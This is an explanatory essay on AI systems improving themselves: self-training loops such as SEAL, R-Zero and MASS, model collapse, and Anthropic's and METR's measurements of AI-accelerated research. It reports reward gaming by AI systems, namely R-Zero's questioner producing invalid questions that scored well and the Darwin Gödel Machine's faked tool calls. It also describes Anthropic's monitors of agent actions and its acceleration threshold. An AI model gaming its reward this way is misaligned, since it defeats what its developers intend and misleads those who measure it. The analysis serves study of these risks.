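1. The model reads a passage and writes five sets of notes, each listing things that follow from the passage.
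2. For each set, the software trains a temporary copy of the model on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The software keeps the set of notes whose copy scored best.
5. After 50 passages, it trains the original model to write notes like the 50 winners.

SEAL rewards notes based on what a model learns from them, whether or not they look good to a reader. In the earlier notation, knowledge of the passages is X, and skill at writing notes is part of the improver I. The loop takes a lot of compute because every score requires a training run. With three runs for each set of notes, a round takes 750 short runs, or about six hours on two H100 chips.

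The researchers ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They then tested it on new passages, one at a time and with 200 in a single training run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
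| The passage and the model's notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned to write notes that were at least as useful to it as those of a much larger model. But the untrained model did even better, scoring 49.4%, when the researchers simply asked it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications. Training with SEAL then raised that score to 55.6%.

Zweiger and colleagues tried five such prompts. On average, the first round added 5.0 points and the second added 1.9, which would make k about 0.4. This is a rough estimate from two rounds, and one prompt gained slightly more in the second round than in the first.

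In another experiment, a much smaller model chose how to train itself to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It could create rotated or reflected versions of the examples and set the speed and length of training. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before SEAL and 72.5% afterwards. However, the researchers used only eight test puzzles, which they picked because a human-written training recipe could solve them all.

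Most of these tests discard the model's updates before the next passage. When the researchers kept the updates and gave the model eight passages in succession, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many facts, so adjusting them for a new fact can disturb old ones. The model did not break down completely, but eight short passages are very few compared with what it would have to absorb if it retrained itself every day. The researchers suggest penalising the model for getting worse at earlier tasks, but they have not tried this.

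SEAL also depends on people for its passages, questions and reference answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any code to change itself, including code that collects data or rebuilds its scaffold. SEAL lets the model choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

### Models that set their own problems

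*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written questions. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to solve a problem made from these parts, which may mean predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that matches several examples. Python checks the answer.

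This approach makes good use of the fact that answers can be easier to check than to produce. The model can set a problem that it can't reliably solve, because Python works out the answer. For example, a model can easily write a ten-line program that shuffles a list, and a computer can easily run it, but the model is prone to errors when it follows the program step by step in words.

The model also needs problems of a suitable difficulty. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

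r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts, 0.125 for one that it solves in seven of eight, and zero for one that it always or never solves. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, and these change as the model improves.

Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The score of a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code rose from 40.2% to 50.4% on a mix of standard coding and mathematics tests. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3-billion version to 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model levelled off while the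 other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

Some of this gain probably came from abilities that ordinary training would also have brought out. Self-play raised the score of the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model by about 7 points, to roughly 47%. The standard instruction-trained version of that model scored 46.7%. Self-play matched this without any human-written problems, which is impressive, but the result doesn't show that self-play takes a model further than other kinds of training.

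### What happened over ten rounds

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran a similar system, R-Zero, for ten rounds. One copy of a 4-billion-weight model, the questioner, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, answers them. R-Zero has no Python to check the answers. Instead, the solver tries each question several times, and the software treats its most common answer as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree, which is meant to show that the question is the right difficulty.

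The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in three rounds, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

Li and colleagues found that the questioner wrote more and more questions that had no proper answer, because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The filter made this worse because it kept questions on which the solver's attempts partly disagreed, and people and models also disagree about questions that make no sense. After filtering, only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions were valid. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine's test for fake tool calls, the system scored well without doing what the researchers wanted.

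The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training set in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalised repeated wording, but the questioner could avoid the penalty by rewording the same problem or changing its numbers. By round ten, the solver's most common answer was right for about 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was training almost entirely on wrong answers.

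To test whether the invalid questions caused some of the decline, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol repair 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for one trained on the original set.

Their improved system, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and compares each new question with eight others to detect repeats. It stayed above R-Zero's best score in every round and reached its own highest score, 51.9%, in round ten. Without the validity check, performance again collapsed in the later rounds. R-Quest had outside help at the start, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions. The solver then got better at recognising them over successive rounds, so the loop improved part of its own evaluator.

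### Model collapse

R-Zero's decline is related to a more general problem called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in a 2024 *Nature* paper, summarised in *Technohybridism* (2026), that training generative models indiscriminately on model-generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. The tails are the rare cases, such as unusual words, minority dialects and little-known facts.

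Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the next model trains only on that text, that model can't learn it. A word five times as common has less than a 1% chance of disappearing in that round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the number of rounds before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original text.

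The same thing happens to the spread of a set of numbers. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to n numbers drawn from the previous model's curve, using the standard maximum-likelihood estimate. On average, the variance after t rounds is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance

With samples of 100 numbers, the variety shrinks by 1% each round, and only 37% remains after 100 rounds. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because each small sample misses a little of the variety and no later round can restore it.

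The risk of collapse depends on whether the human data stays in the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers added each round's synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing the original data. In the word example, the original text would still contain the rare word, so every new model could learn it again. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can still be worse than one trained on the real data alone.

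Checking the outputs helps in a different way, by raising the share of correct ones. In the median example, only 10% of the programs were correct, and unchecked copying might eventually have lost them, but the tests made them the majority. Testing for correctness doesn't preserve variety, however. If nine of the ten correct programs use one method and the tenth uses another, the rarer method can still disappear after a few rounds. A long-running loop therefore needs to maintain variety as well as reject errors, and R-Quest's two checks do roughly this.

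### MASS: improving the scaffold and the weights in turn

A scaffold can also produce better training data. If a model does better work with a scaffold, a developer can train it on records of that work until it does equally well without the scaffold. The developer can then build a better scaffold for the stronger model. Some people discussing plugins in 2023 expected this cycle of "amplification" and "distillation" to matter more than plugins themselves.

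*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system of this kind, called MASS. It uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the work, judge the results and improve the instructions. The system trained on eight research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

For each project, the model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, setting out their roles, the order of work and what each must report. The team carries out the project, and the model compares the result with the best one so far and revises the plan. When this search ends, the team repeats the project 18 times using the best plan, and the model ranks the results. The software then trains the model on the 15 best records, after removing the plan from the prompt, so that it learns to organise the work without being told how. The new model starts the next cycle.

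Lee and colleagues ran two cycles. The final model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's on four research benchmarks. The scores themselves changed less, and they fell slightly on two coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
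| AstaBench (out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (out of 1) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

Score per token can rise because the answers are better or because the model writes less. On MLR-Bench, where an agent carries out a small machine-learning study and writes a paper, most of the improvement came from finishing more often, which is useful but different from doing better research. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the final model delivered 50, with missing papers scored as zero. The delivered papers were no better, averaging 3.07 before and 2.88 after. The same pattern appears on AstaBench.

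The evidence that the model became better at making improvements is stronger. After one cycle, it wrote new team plans, and the original model carried out both these and its own earlier plans. Outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the results of the new plans in 64% of comparisons. Since the same model carried out both sets, the difference came from the plans. The model's agreement with the outside judges also rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%.

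Some of what the model learned was to organise a team without being asked, which the original model could already do but rarely did. On 11 projects, including three it hadn't trained on, the model after one cycle of retraining beat the original in 62% of comparisons. When both received a general instruction to organise a team, it won 53.5%.

Two cycles show that the loop can run again on its own output without immediately getting worse, but not whether the gains would continue. On the three new projects, the first cycle's model won 53.9% of comparisons with the original, and the second cycle's model won 60.8% against the first's. Three projects are far too few to establish that the gains are accelerating, as these figures suggest, and the evaluator's accuracy improved much less in the second cycle. R-Zero was also still improving after two rounds. Like R-Zero, MASS uses the model's own verdicts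 to choose its training data, so it could eventually fail in a similar way.

### How many rounds of gain

The longest run of this kind, R-Quest's, lasted ten rounds and added 5.8 points in mathematics. More than half of that gain came in the first round, so the other nine together added less than 3 points.

| System | Kind of task | What checks the work | Result over repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
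| SEAL | Learning facts from passages | Human-written questions | Gains in both rounds, usually smaller in the second |
| R-Zero | Mathematics | The model's most common answer | Best score in round 3, below the start by round 10 |
| R-Quest | Mathematics | The same, plus checks for validity and repetition | Best score in round 10 |
| MASS | Research projects | The model's own comparisons | Small gains on most research benchmarks over two cycles |

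Absolute Zero is missing from the table because it trains continuously. Other self-play systems have had mixed results. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained agents to search for information, and most of the gain came within about 50 training steps. Further rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026), which used mathematics questions about images, was still improving in its fifth round. Its score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and to 56.6% after two more, a little over one point per round throughout. This is consistent with a k close to 1, though five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline.

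These experiments used models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Absolute Zero's larger models gained more than its smaller ones, so leading models might keep improving for longer. But the long runs were all in mathematics, where most questions have a single right answer. For open-ended research, the evidence is MASS's two cycles, in which the model finished more papers without writing better ones.

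## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

The self-training experiments used small models and needed only a few researchers each. The leading AI companies run a much larger loop, in which staff use current models as coding agents to build the next models, then use those as their coding agents. In the earlier notation, X is the next model and the improver I is the whole company, including its researchers, its computers and the model they work with. A new model improves only one part of I, but models now do much of the work of building their successors.

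### One cycle, and who does each part

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the job of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

1. Researchers decide what the next model should do better and which ideas are worth testing.
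2. Agents write the code for each experiment, run it, fix what breaks and report the results.
3. People decide which results to trust and which changes to adopt. An automated Claude reviewer checks each change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws.
4. The company trains the new model, and agents help to keep the training jobs running.
5. Staff start using the new model, often before the public can, and it takes over step 2 in the next cycle.

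In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days.

People supply the goal in such cases, but often not the method. Anthropic considers Claude at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much worse than them at choosing goals. It has also found that speeding up step 2 moves the delay elsewhere. People can't review code as fast as agents write it, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

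People also see very little of what the agents do. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives Anthropic's figures for August. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which human reviewers get roughly the 50 most urgent.

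### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of this work Claude does, and the table lists the main ones by date. "Merged" code is code the company has accepted into its main codebase. The last two rows come from a securities filing, which Infobae (October 2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

| Period | Measure | Figure |
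|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Share of merged code written by Claude | A few per cent |
| May 2025 | Speedup of a small training program | About 3 times |
| February 2026 | Share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% |
| April 2026 | Speedup of a small training program | About 52 times |
| April–June 2026 | Merged code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| May 2026 | Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% |
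| August 2026 | Share of AI research and development led by Claude | 26% |
| July–September 2026 | Code contributed per engineer, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |
| September 2026 | Share of code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% |

The share of code is probably accurate, and if anything the May figure is too low, because the company counted automatically generated files as not written by Claude. The amount of code per engineer is a much worse guide to productivity. Anthropic called the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. The figure one quarter later is over 45 times. The two figures may not cover exactly the same code, but it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive over a summer.

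Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer used to spend half of each day on it, an agent that wrote all the code instantly would at most double that engineer's output. Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude the company would probably have tolerated the errors.

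In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The training-speed test gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x, and less than a year later Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

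The multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini better indicates how much an agent can improve software that specialists have already tuned. The human figure also covers only one working day, and a person with a few weeks would presumably get well past 4. The rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence that the models got much better at this kind of work, because the test stayed the same.

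Anthropic has also had agents carry out a whole research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It scored their methods by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

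In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the broadest figure, the share of research and development that Claude leads. It also included measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. Campbell (2026) reported the August result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

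The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. When AI leads a task, it does most of the work from a high-level request, and people only supervise. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Over 90% of the work was rated "collaboration" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous.

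The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but Anthropic's own product did the rating. The percentage also doesn't measure how much each task matters. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks but none of those that determine how good the next model will be.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI published a similar account, *Research acceleration*, on 6 September 2026. It announced that the company had met its goal, set in the autumn of 2025, of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

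OpenAI's researchers use coding agents all day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than that of the company's other teams. The researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, and the agents take on more complex tasks and succeed more often. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

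OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their own success, but they describe much the same division of labour, in which humans choose the direction of the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving and how much of the speedup is due to AI.

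Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

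Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured progress on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and it is uncertain how far that progress carries over to other work.

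The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so researchers can compare old and new models even if the new ones get nearly everything right on the older tests. METR estimated how much faster the scores had risen since October 2025 than before.

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
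|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, at 1.9 times the earlier rate. But the 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

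METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making their scores a poor guide to real ability, in which case the 1.4 may be too low. The public data are not enough to tell which is right.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. But the newer, unreleased models also lie above the old trend, which makes a lasting change more likely than a one-off jump. Anthropic's earlier estimate, based on fewer of these models, was about 1.7.

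### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It describes this as a guess with substantial uncertainty.

Interviewees emphasized different factors. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and said that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

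In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast still has to wait for it to run, and it may still fail.

METR also found that, in the areas of model training that matter most, AI could not yet make major advances by itself. Researchers did describe early signs that this might soon change. In the loop METR examined, AI therefore helps people work faster but does not design its own successor.

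### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

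According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The index scores were not redacted, so readers can debate how fast the models improved, but they have much less information about the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

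The missing evidence might not settle the argument. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But without that evidence, outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation, or even know what the alternatives were. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

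Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, so METR reached no conclusion on that. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticises redactions.

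Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. This is a reasonable concern, but outsiders cannot examine any evidence for the 80%, the most important number in the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

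### METR's criticism of the risk reports

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think the report adequately supported it.

METR mainly criticized a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on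 non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic published its second report in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had become too easy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

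The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The small difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses the number 2.

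### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will treat a model as more dangerous, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra gives the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
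- This is plausibly due to AI automating research and development, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the same week as METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR is more cautious and addresses an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

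Cotra's case is a natural reading of METR's main result. METR's best estimate is a doubling, most of which it attributes to AI. The policy also covers progress that Anthropic expects, so the company can't wait for a full year of data. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

However, the ratio under the policy could be well below 1.9. The policy compares the past year with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which METR thinks may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. METR's figure also covers well-specified tasks rather than the overall capabilities the policy refers to.

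Whether AI must account for the whole doubling also matters. If progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring the rate to about 1.8 times the original. The company could be judged just short of the threshold on a strict reading, or to have crossed it months ago on a lenient one. The estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2, so in practice the answer depends on how much doubt Anthropic thinks a warning threshold should tolerate. Cotra's reading seems more sensible because the threshold is meant to give early warning.

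### The November time horizons

METR also measures publicly available models, and those results don't depend on Anthropic's permission. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models have time horizons of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

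The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but they did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

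The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR measures a task's difficulty by the average time of the people who completed it, ignoring those who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowance for such problems, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 hours or 62. A factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress at the current pace, so even an error this large would not change the general picture much.

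Time horizons don't clearly confirm the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours a year after that. Time horizons therefore grew about 22 times in the first year and 8 times in the second. Three models are too few to show that progress slowed, but most of the first year's gain came before agents wrote more than a small part of Anthropic's code, so rapid progress on this measure can be explained without AI systems doing the research.

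### Sceptical arguments and the replies to them

Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit if people believe that their models are close to automating research. Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn, and rapid self-improvement appeals to investors. Its figures also rely partly on Claude's assessments of Claude. But Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate, because under its own policy, admitting to a twofold acceleration has consequences. In August, its public figure sounded lower than its private estimate.

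METR has less reason to exaggerate, and its finding went against expectations. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR depends on companies for access, but it does not appear to be trying to please its host, since it published a complaint about missing evidence and suggested that the host's wording was misleading.

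Benchmark tuning is a more serious problem. A company can raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests, without making its models much more useful. Tuning that added the same few points every year would raise scores without making them accelerate, so tuning can explain an acceleration only if it has increased. It may well have, because companies have put a great deal of effort into training on coding and other checkable tasks. METR also based its overall judgement on evidence other than benchmarks, which might resolve the objection, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

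The objection about lines of code is right, but it does not affect METR's main estimate, which depends on how good the finished models are. Useless code from agents would not have made the models improve faster. Other explanations for the faster improvement are harder to dismiss. METR ruled out training compute, but not hiring, better ideas or a slow period beforehand. Its figure of 80% is an attempt to weigh these possibilities, and the range of uncertainty around it is wide.

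A METR study from August found no clear acceleration in public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun. Research could still be accelerating at Anthropic, which has far more compute than the contestants, has stronger unreleased models and keeps its discoveries secret. However, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from inside the company, where few outsiders have access.

On this evidence, AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a meaningful amount. The best single estimate is that it has doubled the rate of progress, though a factor of 1.3 would not be surprising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, one change in the rate of progress can't show whether the rate will keep rising or has settled at a new level. Cotra also infers from the doubling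 how much faster individual researchers must be working, but this inference depends on further assumptions about how research responds to labour and compute.

### Why this loop needs a laboratory

Tools are essential to this cycle, as people who made the plugin argument in 2023 expected. A model without them could not do step 2. From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged stayed the same, although the company had three generations of Claude by the end of 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions into an editor. It rose faster in 2026 as models became able to work alone for longer. The models also improved over this period, so the increase was not due to tools alone.

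The 2023 argument left out everything around that step. Anyone with a subscription can run a recent Claude model in Claude Code, with much the same tools that Anthropic's engineers have. They can ask the agent to improve its scaffold, or to train a small model overnight as Karpathy's agent does. But they can't have it retrain Claude, because Anthropic keeps the weights. Training a leading model also takes an enormous number of chips, and testing ideas for the training run takes even more. Mowshowitz quotes a loose estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

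The loop also needs training data that outsiders don't have, including problems whose answers can be reliably checked, and people who can tell which promising results will hold in a much larger model. Each cycle includes months of training and testing, so it runs more slowly than a loop of plugins would. Because of these requirements, a few companies own all the parts, and their managers can decide how quickly to run it.

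## Whether faster AI research keeps speeding itself up

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which is a single speedup. If the pace stays at that level, three years will bring six years of progress at the old pace, which is a lot but not an explosion. If the pace doubles again each year, three years will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress. The two paths look the same for the first year, and only about one year of data exists, so the data can't yet distinguish them.

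Progress can also speed up without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. The new training method behind those models did not guarantee that another would follow. Acceleration that AI itself causes could sustain itself, because each gain adds to the effort that goes into the next. Whether it does depends mostly on how quickly the research gets harder.

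### Research effort, better software and harder ideas

Economists measure software quality by how little compute a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Research effort is everything that goes into finding such savings, including people, AI agents and compute for experiments.

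More research effort improves the software. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, which increases research effort again. But researchers also use up the easy ideas, so each doubling of software quality takes more work than the last.

The balance between these effects depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total work doubles quality twice. If r is 0.5, the total work has to double twice for quality to double once.

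Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take the following times.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 20 months |
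| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 27 years |

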